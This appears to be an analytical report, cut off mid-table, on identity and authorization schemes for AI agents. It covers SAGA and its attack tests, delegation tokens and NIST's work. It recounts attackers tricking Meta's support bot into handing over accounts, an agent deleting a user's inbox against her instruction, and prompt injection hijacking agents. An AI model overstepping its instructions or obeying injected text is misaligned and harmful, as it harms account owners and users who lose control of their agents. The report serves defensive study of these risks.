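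Meta had deliberately given the bot the ability to reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* says that in March the company announced AI support, including password resets, for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. People who lost their accounts said they had no way to take the problem to a human. Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, puts the number of hacked accounts in the tens of thousands, but Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) noted that there was no official count.

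Unlike the agent in the inbox case, Meta's bot was doing a job it was authorized to do. Meta wanted it to help people who were locked out, but it helped the wrong people. Engadget reports that the bot apparently relied on the requester's location, which is weak evidence of identity because many people share a location and anyone can fake one.

Better identity checks on the person making the request would have prevented most of the harm. OffSeq's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026), a summary of the Krebs report, says that the attack failed against accounts protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone. A verifiable identity for the agent would only have confirmed that the bot was Meta's support assistant, which nobody doubted.

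The other remedies mostly depend on the same check of whether the person making the request owns the account. A stricter policy could have forbidden the bot to change an email address unless the owner confirmed the change from the old one, which is a way of identifying the owner. An approval step would have worked if the request went to the account's owner, but a Meta employee would have needed some way to tell the owner from an impostor. Denying the bot any power over passwords would also have prevented the takeovers, but the bot could not then have provided the service Meta built it for. Stopping the bot quickly would have protected only later victims. Meta eventually issued an emergency patch, but the account holders could not stop the bot themselves.

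OpenClaw's security documentation recommends deciding first who can talk to the bot and then where it may act, while assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model. Meta's bot failed at the first step. Yue's agent passed that step because only she gave it orders, but it failed at the second.

### How often this happens

These incidents don't show how often agents fail. The many articles about Yue's inbox all rely on one person's posts, which spread partly because Yue's job is to make AI follow instructions. Few people would have heard about the same loss if it had happened to someone in an unrelated job.

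Incident databases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database's entry on the inbox deletion, *Incident 1542* (2026), rests on a single news report, and the editors created it in June, almost four months after the event. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) comes from a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sources. Counts from either source depend on what journalists cover as well as on what agents do.

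They also leave out the tasks that went well. Goldman's article describes an agent that arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it, and told its user when it was done. Successes like this don't usually prompt incident reports. Unless we know how many inboxes OpenClaw has tidied without trouble, we cannot say how rare Yue's experience was.

One well-documented case shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Deployers could help measure that by publishing how many tasks their agents attempt and how often users have to reverse the result. Researchers could give an agent Yue's instruction in a thousand copies of a large inbox, with and without compaction, and count how many times it waits. The comparison would also test her explanation.

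## Verifiable agent identities: what they prove and what they leave open

OpenAI's white paper had only a short section on giving each running agent an identifier. Six months later, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out what such an identifier would attach to, what information it would carry and who would use it.

### An ID for each running agent

Chan and colleagues attach their ID to an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with one AI system. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to find its maintenance record. A user account can't do this because it doesn't distinguish between a user's agents. An API token, which works like a password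 for programs, usually identifies the user or their device at one service, so other services can't use it to recognise the same agent.

Besides the identifier, the ID holds or links to information about the agent, which could be almost anything useful, including past incidents, test results and the agent's instructions. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of incidents, and links to any agents that started this one or that it started. Their list does not include the user's name, which they think it may be appropriate to include only where the stakes are high, and perhaps to show only to the authorities.

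The people and services that deal with an agent benefit most from its ID. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. The forums block its ID and report it to the deployer, who investigates, may shut it down and may then tell the user, who is the last to hear. In another, the police trace the IDs of agents making scam calls back to the agent that started them, and from there to the person behind it, who is the suspect. Users gain some information about other people's agents. For example, Alice could check that an auditor had found no prompt injections in Bob's agent before she sent it anything sensitive, but that gives her no control over her own agent.

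An ID is reliable only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its stated author and belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues think existing tools such as encrypted connections and digital signatures could establish all of this. They leave aside whether the author is trustworthy and whether the information is accurate. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so an ID that linked to the card could have passed every check and still have been out of date.

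It is also unclear who would issue IDs to agents that people run themselves, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, but leave the details to others. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

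### Delegating authority with three tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the user's grant of authority. They build on two standards that most people have used without knowing it. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's itinerary from an airline without learning their airline password. OpenID Connect extends it so that people can log in to one site with an account from another, such as Google. The scheme would work like this for Alice:

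1. Alice logs in to an OpenID provider, the company that vouches for her. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. The agent gets a token of its own, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. Alice signs a delegation token. It contains references to her ID token and the agent's token, such as their hashes, so nobody can reuse it for a different user or agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
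4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, such as an airline. The service verifies them with the provider, confirms that they belong together and compares the request with the permission.

The delegation token can always be traced to a user, whereas Chan and colleagues' ID can leave the user out. The token can also include information about the agent's weaknesses for a service to use. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can and gives it a specialist's video assessment, but the agent reads only text. It makes a recommendation without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If a token had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have requested a human review.

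With this approach, Alice may have to log in again to authorize the agent at each service, and the OpenID provider can see every service the agent visits.

The permissions in a delegation token have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce, but most people would rather write them in plain English. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate. A user might say that the agent can read and write to the folders about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders. The model finds the relevant folders and drafts a formal policy that allows access to the project folders and denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user then reviews the draft, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

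The policy covers resources (files, databases, websites) because software can list and block them individually, whereas a task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to define. Once the policy is in force, the file system blocks access to the folder even if the agent misunderstood the instruction or was tricked, a kind of limit that Yue's inbox lacked.

However, the user has to spot any mistakes in the translation, which gets harder as policies grow. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model draft a looser policy than the user asked for. South and colleagues leave tests of translation reliability to future work. They also warn of "contextual drift", in which an old instruction no longer fits new resources. If someone adds a folder called "financials2024" to the project in January, the user's sentence covers it but the approved policy might not.

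### How current schemes issue and check credentials

*AI Identity*, the survey of standards for agents, covers several schemes that put parts of this into practice.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, issues a certificate only after checking details of the requesting program, such as which machine it runs on and which software image it came from, against those on record. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get an agent's certificate just by requesting it. Two programs with certificates can verify each other and open an encrypted connection. The company Block uses SPIFFE in production along with OAuth. A certificate is good evidence of which program is running, but not of what it will do next.

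The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, uses OAuth 2.1 to control access. An MCP server checks that the agent's token is valid and has the right scopes, or permissions. But according to AI Identity, an agent that has logged in to a server can use every tool there, with no separate check for each one. If a mail server offers tools for searching, sending and deleting, an agent that only needs to search could also delete messages.

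Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for agents from different organisations. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, its skills and the authentication it requires. The publisher can sign the card so that others can verify who published it and that nobody has changed it. Nobody checks that the contents are true, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, comes closest to South and colleagues' scheme. It proposes credentials that bind each agent to its human or organisational owner. The agent would also sign every request with its private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The draft is at an early stage, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when the survey came out in April 2026.

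The survey concludes that authentication is the most mature part of the field, and that authorization works in simple cases where one user delegates to one agent. But in an industry poll it cites, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper in February 2026 to prepare for a project that would demonstrate these standards on real agents. They describe the project's scope, the standards it might use and possible use cases. They also ask reviewers how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that the human can approve its actions, whether authorization can change when an agent gets access to new tools, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorization. They limit the project to agents inside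 an enterprise, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. Any work on agents from untrusted outside sources would come in a later phase. Alice's employer could therefore use the results to manage her agent, but they would give Bob little help in deciding whether to let it in.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a November conference session. In an August blog post that drew on those responses, NIST called consumer agents the harder problem, because businesses have little control over how those agents identify themselves and work on credentials that bind agents to consumers is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September and published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity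 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), now offers a summary of the comments. The demonstration was still being planned in November, nine months after the concept paper.

### A valid credential and an unwanted ticket

Suppose Alice's agent also books her travel, under a scheme like that of South and colleagues. On 1 March she signs a delegation token that lets the agent buy flights from one booking site, for up to $400 each, until the end of the month. She tells it to book a flight to Lisbon, where she plans to visit a client, once the fare drops below $200. On 10 March the client phones to cancel the visit, and Alice forgets to tell the agent. Two days later the fare drops to $180 and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

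| What the site checks | What this establishes | Why the purchase passes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the request | It came from a holder of the agent's private key | The agent did send it |
| Agent's token | The provider has registered this agent | Alice registered it |
| Alice's ID token | The provider vouches for Alice | She is who the token says |
| Delegation token | Alice gave this agent authority | She signed it on 1 March |
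| Expiry and revocation | The authority is still in force | It has 19 days left, and she hasn't revoked it |
| Scope | The purchase is of a permitted kind and price | It is a flight, on this site, for under $400 |

Every check gives the correct answer. Neither the site nor the agent can detect that the meeting has been cancelled. The result would be the same if the meeting had gone ahead but a prompt injection in a travel review had caused the agent to book the wrong city.

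New payment standards would add another check. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifying authority, describes several of them. Visa's standard authenticates agents to merchants. Google's records the user's authorization in signed "mandates" bound to the transaction's contents, which should prevent anyone from substituting a more expensive ticket afterwards. If Alice had to sign the mandate at checkout, she would probably remember that the trip was cancelled, but signing at every checkout is per-action approval with a signature added. If she had instead signed a mandate on 1 March for any Lisbon flight under $200, the purchase would match it despite the cancellation.

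The checks are still worth having. They would have stopped a stranger from using Alice's account, and the scope would have stopped the agent from buying a $900 ticket.

### Four gaps

The ticket example is a favorable case for identity schemes, because the site received all three tokens and the agent signed its request. With only the agent's own credential, the site would have known which agent was buying but not who was responsible for it. A SPIFFE certificate identifies a program and a signed agent card identifies a publisher, but neither has to identify a user. The delegation token does identify the user, and SAGA also binds each agent to its user. But it becomes unclear again who is responsible when agents pass work to each other. Suppose Alice's agent hires another to find fares, and that agent hires a third to pay. *AI Identity* reports that no deployed protocol can prove which person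 authorized an action three or four steps down such a chain.

An identity also doesn't limit what an agent does. Scopes make this gap much narrower in delegation schemes, but they limit what an agent can access more than what it does with that access. Alice's agent could buy ten tickets at $180 each, since each is under the $400 limit. *Provable Authority* would prevent this by counting each purchase against a total as well as checking its price, then issuing a single-use credential. Someone must also enforce these limits. South and colleagues acknowledge that this may be left to the service the agent is using, here a booking site that earns money from the sale.

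The purchase went wrong because nothing responded to the change in Alice's plans. Expiry helps only if she guesses the right date, and revocation only if she remembers the agent. The CAEP protocol lets an identity provider notify services as soon as it withdraws a permission, so they don't have to wait for the token to expire. This would have made a revocation take effect faster, but Alice never revoked anything. South and colleagues also mention an existing protocol that could let her change the rules for all her agents in one place. That would give her more control, although she would still have to notice that a rule needed changing.

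Finally, a credential doesn't necessarily leave a record that ties each message to its sender. If Alice disputes the charge, her signature on the delegation token proves that she authorized the agent, but not that the agent sent this particular order. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, including someone who copied one from a log file. AI Identity adds that calls through MCP are logged separately for each tool, with no reference to the consent that authorized them. Signing every request, as the internet draft proposes and as MAGIQ does for messages between agents, would mostly solve this problem. But a signature can't distinguish between copies of an agent that share a key or show whether a prompt injection caused the order.

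Booth and colleagues raise much the same questions about binding, changing context and audit trails, which suggests that these problems are recognised by more than just people promoting a rival system.

### What advocates of identity claim

Avizheh and colleagues are right that verifiable identities are not enough for user control, but few, if any, seem to disagree. Chan and colleagues write that IDs "cannot wholly prevent undesirable behavior", since people can lend an ID or use it to buy things for others, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. South and colleagues devote a large part of their paper to limiting what agents can do. NIST calls strong identity a foundation and also asks for tightly scoped permissions. AI Identity describes "behavioral contracts", which attach rules of conduct to an agent's identity record and can shut the agent down if it breaks them.

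The criticism applies to bare identifiers, such as an agent card or a program's certificate. Delegation schemes already have scopes, expiry dates and revocation, so criticism of them has to be limited to how easily a user can change the rules, what the rules can cover (total spending as well as the price of each purchase, for instance) and whether anyone other than the seller enforces them.

Revocation also depends on identity. If Alice had remembered the Lisbon trip on 11 March, she could have revoked her travel agent's authority without affecting her calendar agent, and the booking site would have refused the order. If both agents had used her password, she would have had to change it, which would have cut off both.

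### When the agent changes and its name does not

All these schemes depend on a credential continuing to refer to the same thing. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, argue that this fails for robots that keep learning after deployment. Such a robot forms memories, acquires skills and may get a new underlying model from its supplier, all under the same name. After a month, they say, the label refers to something that no longer exists. They object to delegation on similar grounds, because the user sets the scope when granting authority and nothing prompts a review when the agent learns to do more. One of their examples is NVIDIA's ASPIRE, which writes and keeps its own robot skills and raised its success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks from 4 to 31 per cent without human help.

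AI Identity describes a proposal to tie an agent's identity to its model by including a hash of the model's parameters in the identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Qin and colleagues reply that the first update would then invalidate it, and that people deploy learning robots because they want them to change. Chan and colleagues would issue a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes. This is more practical, but it doesn't cover an agent that changes by accumulating memories.

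Qin and colleagues instead attach the identity to a written boundary that states the robot's purpose, its prohibited actions and its authority. The identifier is a hash of that document. The robot can learn freely inside the boundary, while software outside the model checks the effect of each action. Widening the boundary requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash. The guarantee holds only if the software classifies effects correctly, which Qin and colleagues consider an open problem for unrestricted actions. They built a system of this kind and tell readers to take that into account when weighing their examples. They know of no documented robotics incident in which a supplier replaced the model while keeping the same name.

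The argument applies in part to software agents. If the deployer replaces the model behind Alice's travel agent, the new model can still buy only flights under $400, because the booking site enforces that limit regardless of the model. Information about the agent, such as test results or a record of past incidents, becomes less reliable because it may describe the old model. Alice trusted the agent to buy flights under $400 because it had booked sensibly for months, and that record may also be a poor guide to how the new model will behave. Requiring a new signature after each change of model would at least prompt her to reconsider. Under Qin and colleagues' proposal, though, the operator holds the signing key, and when someone subscribes to an agent, the operator is probably the deployer rather than the user.

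## SAGA: users set who may contact their agents

In SAGA (Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems), the user holds the signing key. Syros and colleagues designed it because earlier proposals for agent identity and delegation were "purely theoretical" and gave users no way to manage their agents. They built it and tested it on agents that schedule meetings, file expenses and write blog posts.

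A delegation token like the one South and colleagues describe limits what an agent may do at a service such as an airline. SAGA lets users limit which other agents may contact their agents, how often and for how long. It depends on a central service, the Provider, which keeps the directory of users and agents and enforces each user's rules about contact. Once the Provider allows two agents to make contact, they communicate directly.

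### Registering a user and an agent

Alice first opens an account with the Provider, using her email address as her identifier and choosing a passphrase. She generates a pair of signing keys, and a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for public keys) issues a certificate linking the public key to her address. Before accepting the account, the Provider verifies her identity through an outside service, such as an OpenID Connect login. This check is meant to stop agents from opening accounts and registering copies of themselves.

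Next, she registers her calendar agent. Its identifier combines her address with a name she picks, giving alice@company.com:calendar_agent. She lists the device it runs on and its network address, and generates three kinds of key pair for it:

| Key pair | Lifetime | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Connection key | Until Alice replaces it | Proves which agent is at the other end of an encrypted connection |
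| Access-control key | Until Alice replaces it | Helps create the shared secret that protects an access token |
| One-time keys | One use each, supplied in batches | Each lets another agent request one access token |

Alice signs a statement containing the agent's identifier, device, network address and long-term public keys, and the Provider's public key. She also signs each one-time public key. Anyone with her certificate can then verify that she approved this agent on this device. If the agent runs on a laptop, Alice would presumably need to sign a new statement each time the laptop joins another network and gets a new address.

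The Provider checks that no other agent has the same identifier or address and verifies the signatures. It stores the public keys with Alice's contact policy, while her agent keeps its private keys. The Provider then signs the record and returns the signature, which the agent can show to others as proof of registration.

### A contact policy with four rules

A contact policy is a list of rules. Each rule has a pattern, which describes the identifiers of other agents, and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys that each matching agent may have. Syros and colleagues give a sample policy for an agent that we can imagine belongs to Alice's colleague Carol. In its patterns, an asterisk stands for any text.

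| Pattern | Who matches | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | Alice's calendar agent | 15 |
| \*@company.com:calendar_agent | Any calendar agent at the company | 10 |
| \*@company.com:\* | Any agent at the company | 25 |
| bob@mail.com:\* | Any of Bob's agents | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the top three patterns. The Provider applies only the most specific one, so the agent gets 15 keys. Her email agent matches only the third pattern and gets 25. Carol may have wanted the calendar agent to get fewer keys, but a user who adds a special rule for a trusted colleague could easily reduce that colleague's access by mistake. Some patterns are also hard to rank by specificity. For example, "alice@company.com:\*" and "\*@company.com:calendar_agent" each specify one half of the identifier.

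An agent that matches no pattern gets no key.

Each key can be used to get one access token, and each token allows a limited number of requests, called its quota. With a quota of ten, Alice's agent can make at most 15 × 10 = 150 requests before Carol has to renew its budget. It will often make fewer, because both agents discard a token once they finish the task. If every task took five requests, the 15 tokens would cover only 75 requests. The policy contains only the number of keys, and Carol's agent sets the quota when it creates a token, so Carol needs to know both numbers to work out how much contact she has allowed.

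The Provider counts keys separately for each agent that makes contact, not for each user. If Bob registered ten agents, each could have 100 keys. The only limit on the total is the number of one-time keys Carol has uploaded, because requests fail when none are left. Bob's agents might therefore use up the supply and leave none for Alice's agents.

### How an agent gets an access token

When Alice's agent contacts Carol's for the first time, the exchange works like this:

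1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Carol's. The Provider checks Carol's policy and the remaining budget. If they allow it, the Provider sends the address and public keys of Carol's agent with a single one-time key, and lowers the remaining budget from 15 to 14.
2. Alice's agent verifies Carol's signatures on this information, which would reveal a false address or key.
3. The agents open an encrypted connection and verify each other's certificates. Alice's agent presents the one-time key and its own registration record, signed by the Provider.
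4. Carol's agent verifies the record, and the two agents compute a shared secret.
5. Carol's agent creates an access token, encrypts it with a key derived from the secret, and sends it to Alice's agent.
6. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request. Each time, Carol's agent checks that it issued the token to this agent, that the token has not expired, and that some of the quota is left.

The shared secret comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret number even if someone reads everything they send. In an example with very small numbers, both parties start with the public numbers 5 and 23. One chooses the secret number 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other chooses 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The first party then computes the remainder for 19⁶, the second computes it for 8¹⁵, and both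 get 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 19 would have to work out one of the secret exponents, which is easy here but infeasible with numbers of a realistic size.

SAGA uses a version of this exchange based on elliptic curves, which produces a 256-bit secret. The two secret inputs are the private half of Carol's one-time key and the private half of the access-control key of Alice's agent. The token also names that access-control key, so another agent that steals the token can't use it without stealing the key as well.

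The token's other fields are a random number, the issue time, the expiry time and the quota. Syros and colleagues describe tokens as scoped to a task, but none of these fields specifies the task. The scoping seems to consist only of discarding the token after the task.

Ordinary software outside the language model checks budgets and tokens. An attacker who manipulates Carol's model into continuing the conversation therefore still cannot get an eleventh request accepted.

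### Blocking a contact and deactivating an agent

Carol can change her policy through the Provider at any time. To block Alice's agent, she sets its budget to −1. If an agent she still wants to allow has used up its budget, she can reset the count and upload more keys. She can also ask the Provider to deactivate her own agent, which stops all new contact with it. SAGA lets users deactivate only agents they registered, so she cannot deactivate Alice's.

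Blocking an agent stops it from getting new keys, but may not cancel a token it already has. Syros and colleagues say at one point that a token stops working once the recipient removes the agent from the contact list. However, the checks they specify for each request cover only the token's owner, expiry and quota. With only those checks, the former colleague's agent could keep asking Alice for meetings until its token expired or reached its quota. This should be easy to fix, because the receiving agent stores a copy of every token it issues and could delete the copy when its user blocks someone.

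The quota limits the damage a compromised agent can do after it is blocked, and the budget limits the damage if nobody notices. Say an attacker takes over Alice's agent when it has made four of the ten requests on its first token. If Carol blocks it at once, the attacker has at most six requests left. If nobody notices, Carol's policy still permits Alice's agent, so the attacker can keep collecting new keys and make up to 6 + 14 × 10 = 146 requests. The attacker can do the same to everyone else whose policy permits the agent. Copying the agent would not help much, because the copies have the same identity and keys and so share the same quotas and budgets.

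Alice can deactivate the compromised agent, but other people's agents may still honour its existing tokens. The program also keeps running on her laptop and can still use her calendar, because the Provider controls neither. Someone in Summer Yue's position would still have had to run to her computer to stop the agent. In their slides for NDSS 2026, a computer security conference, Syros and colleagues promise users "full control over agent registration, access, and shutdown". This overstates users' control over shutdown, because SAGA can cut an agent off from other agents but cannot stop its program.

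### Attack tests and formal proofs

Syros and colleagues tested their software against eight kinds of malicious agent:

| What the malicious agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | The encrypted connection fails |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | The receiving agent ends the session |
| Presents an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent closes the connection |
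| Presents another agent's registration record as its own | The Provider's signature does not match the impostor's details |
| Uses a token issued to another agent | The receiving agent finds that the access-control keys differ |
| Tries to contact an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider refuses to issue a one-time key |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The Provider requires a verified human |
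| Misbehaves with a valid token | It can continue until the token expires or reaches its quota |

The slides describe all eight attacks as "successfully mitigated", but SAGA blocks seven and only limits the last. For a user who chooses contacts carefully, the last is probably the most important, because a trusted agent that goes wrong will usually have a valid token. The test of self-registration is not very informative, since Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot get past the human verification. The tests show that the software works as designed, but the designers chose the attacks themselves, so the results can't rule out attacks they didn't think of.

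Formal proofs can rule out attacks that nobody has listed. According to the slides, Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs for checking security protocols. They assumed an attacker who can intercept messages and write new ones but can't break the underlying cryptography. They proved that registration is authenticated and that communication between agents is authenticated and secret. Within the model, a stranger on the network therefore can't register an agent in Alice's name, impersonate her agent or read its messages.

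None of these properties concerns budgets. In the abstract of their conference paper, Syros and colleagues describe the tokens' fine-grained control over interactions as having "formal security guarantees", which sounds broader than the properties listed on the slides. Avizheh and colleagues also note that the ProVerif proofs cover basic properties of messages, without a security model for how users define policies or how SAGA enforces them. The evidence that Alice's agent can't get a sixteenth key therefore comes from the protocol's design and the attack tests, not from a proof.

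### Speed and exposure

Registration takes the Provider about a fifth of a second for each user and again for each agent, but it happens only once. The recurring cost is getting new tokens. If an agent makes *m* requests and each token has a quota of *Q*, then:

added time = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈*m* ÷ *Q*⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, because an agent needs a whole new token even for one extra request. The cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds. In the main comparison, with agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the American west coast and a quota of ten, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. If each task needed one token, the round trip took about 158 milliseconds. At that speed, 100 requests would cost:

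| Quota | Tokens needed | Added time | Requests possible with one stolen token and its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 seconds | 10 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.66 seconds | 30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.165 seconds | 100 |

Raising the quota from one to ten saves almost 15 seconds. Raising it from ten to a hundred saves another second and a half but lets a thief make ten times as many requests.

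Syros and colleagues measured SAGA's overhead on three tasks with invented data, starting with the half-hour meeting between two calendar agents. In the expenses task, two agents searched their users' inboxes for receipts from a conference trip to New Orleans and submitted a joint report for $2,140. In the writing task, the agents of a legal expert and a machine learning expert wrote a blog post about AI and privacy. The agents completed all three tasks. The language models took 50 seconds for the meeting, 27 for the expenses and about six minutes for the blog post. SAGA added 0.165 seconds, which was just under 0.6 per cent of the total for the expense report and about 0.3 per cent for the meeting.

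SAGA's overhead takes up a larger share of the total time when models are faster. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, ran a meeting task that took a newer model only about eight seconds. SAGA added roughly a third of a second in their more widely spread set-up, or about 3.5 per cent of the total.

Even so, a low quota would be practical for most users. In the printed calendar conversation, the agent that started it sent five messages. With a quota of one, it would have needed five tokens, which would have added less than a second to a task that took almost a minute. The better argument for high quotas is that they reduce the load on the Provider, which has to answer every request for a key.

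The slides plot capacity against token lifetimes of up to 24 hours and give a figure of about 270 million agents when the Provider's directory is split across seven groups of machines. If each of those agents asked for one key a day, the Provider would receive about 187,500 requests a minute, which is within the range of 100,000 to 200,000 that Syros and colleagues report for key operations. The figure therefore seems to assume tokens that last a day. With one-hour tokens, the same machines would serve about 11 million agents. A day-long token might also let a blocked agent keep sending requests until the token expired, if its quota lasted that long. Laws and colleagues add that SAGA's code does not include a Provider that is replicated and split across machines, so they had to build one for their own experiments.

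### What contact policies leave out

SAGA's budgets limit only incoming requests, which Avizheh and colleagues give as the reason MAGIQ adds limits on outgoing ones. Alice cannot use her policy to stop her own agent from contacting Carol's, or to limit how many agents it contacts in a day. If it starts to pester her colleagues, they have to rely on their own policies until she notices and deactivates it. Her policy also doesn't cover the agent's use of files, email or other tools, which requires separate rules. SAGA would not have protected Yue's inbox, because no other agent was trying to contact hers.

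A quota also limits the number of requests regardless of their content. In the expenses task, one agent asked for the costs of a trip, and the other replied with a hotel bill, two meals, a registration fee and its user's email address. A request for every message about the colleague's salary would have used the same amount of quota. The slides list defence against prompt injection as a "non-goal", so a permitted agent can also send text designed to hijack the agent that reads it.

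Syros and colleagues suggest filling these gaps by combining SAGA with the Model Context Protocol for access to tools, defences against prompt injection, and techniques that restrict the personal data available to an agent. Restricting data would help with the salary example, because an agent that can see only the receipts from New Orleans has no salary messages to disclose. A defence against prompt injection would make a trusted agent less likely to turn malicious.

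But these combinations are only proposed, and the published experiments tested none of them. MCP does little to control tool use, since an agent that has logged in to a server can use everything on it. None of the suggestions limits outgoing contact. Users would also have to keep several sets of rules consistent. If Alice stopped working with a client, she would have to remove the client's agent from her contact policy and separately withdraw her own agent's access to the client's files.

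Human verification is another weak point. SAGA needs it to trace agents to people and to prevent one attacker from creating many agents under different names. A login service can confirm that someone controls an account, but the same person may have several accounts. If Carol blocks one, the person can try again with another. A passport check would be harder to evade, but it would give the Provider more sensitive data and exclude people without a passport.

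Carol's policy offers some protection here, because an unfamiliar account gets no keys unless it matches one of her patterns. Broader patterns give less protection. The rule for "\*@company.com:\*" is reasonably safe if the company controls who gets an address, but the same rule for a free email service would admit anyone who signed up.

### Trusting the Provider

All of this assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. An insider at the cloud company that hosts it, or an attacker who breaks in, could make it break the protocol. Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped design SAGA, carried out 16 attacks that a dishonest Provider could make. Such a Provider could shut out legitimate users, admit unverified ones, leak personal data, permit forbidden contacts or prevent permitted ones. It could also ignore a user's changes while confirming that it had made them, so Carol would believe she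 had blocked an agent that could still reach hers.

Carol's signatures limit this somewhat. The Provider can't invent one-time keys for her agent, because she has to sign them, but it can give the real ones to the wrong agents. The signatures are also only as trustworthy as the certificate that links Carol to her signing key. The protocol requires an outside authority to issue that certificate, but in the test implementation of SAGA the Provider issued it.

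Laws and colleagues built and measured three remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Throughput compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | Several copies of the Provider's components must agree on each operation | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares users' requests with changes in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users run test actions for which they know the correct result | About 85% |

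Full protection prevents dishonest changes as long as enough of the copies remain honest. Tolerating one dishonest copy requires four copies, compared with three for an ordinary failure, and the copies have to exchange many more messages. An authorization takes about two and a half seconds instead of a third of a second, which a user waiting for a meeting might accept. But the Provider's throughput also falls to 1 per cent of its former level, so it could serve far fewer agents.

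Monitoring and auditing are cheaper because they detect attacks instead of preventing them. The monitor caught every attack in the experiment after a short delay, but it requires users to trust the cloud operator. Auditing does not. For example, a user can register a test agent, revoke it and then try to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the Provider did not carry out the revocation. Laws and colleagues calculate the average time until an audit detects a dishonest Provider as:

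time to detection = *δ* ÷ (1 − (1 − *αq*)^*m*)

Here *m* is the number of checks in each round, *δ* is the time between rounds, *α* is the chance that the Provider cheats on a given request, and *q* is the chance that a check detects cheating. With four perfect checks every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats on 30 per cent of requests would go undetected for about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats on 1 per cent for more than six minutes.

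The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. If it singled out Carol, other users' audits would not detect it, and she would have to test it with her own agent. She would also have trouble leaving. SAGA could support several Providers, but Syros and colleagues say the protocols for connecting them still need designing, so moving to another could mean losing touch with the agents registered at the first.

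Laws and colleagues also propose a mixed system that fully protects the most sensitive agents and monitors the rest. However, making copies agree doesn't stop any of them from leaking what they store, and audits can't detect someone quietly reading the database. An insider who read it could still learn a good deal, because each user's contact policy lists the people they deal with.

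## MAGIQ: signed budgets for agents' interactions

A SAGA policy limits who may contact Alice's agent, but not whom her agent may contact. MAGIQ limits both, as well as how many messages an agent may send in one conversation and how long the conversation may last. Avizheh and colleagues kept SAGA's central Provider and most of its registration process, but replaced its access tokens with budgets that the user signs. They also wanted others to be able to trace each message to an agent and its user.

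### Limits in both directions

Two agents exchange messages in a one-to-one session, which can span several encrypted connections. In a one-to-many session, a coordinating agent runs several one-to-one sessions for the same task under one overall budget. Alice's calendar agent would use a one-to-one session to arrange lunch with Carol, and a one-to-many session to find a time that suits Carol, Bob and two others.

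Users can set four kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | May contact any email agent at the company | The Provider |
| Sessions | Up to 20 with each of them | The Provider |
| Messages | Up to 10 per session | The agent at the other end |
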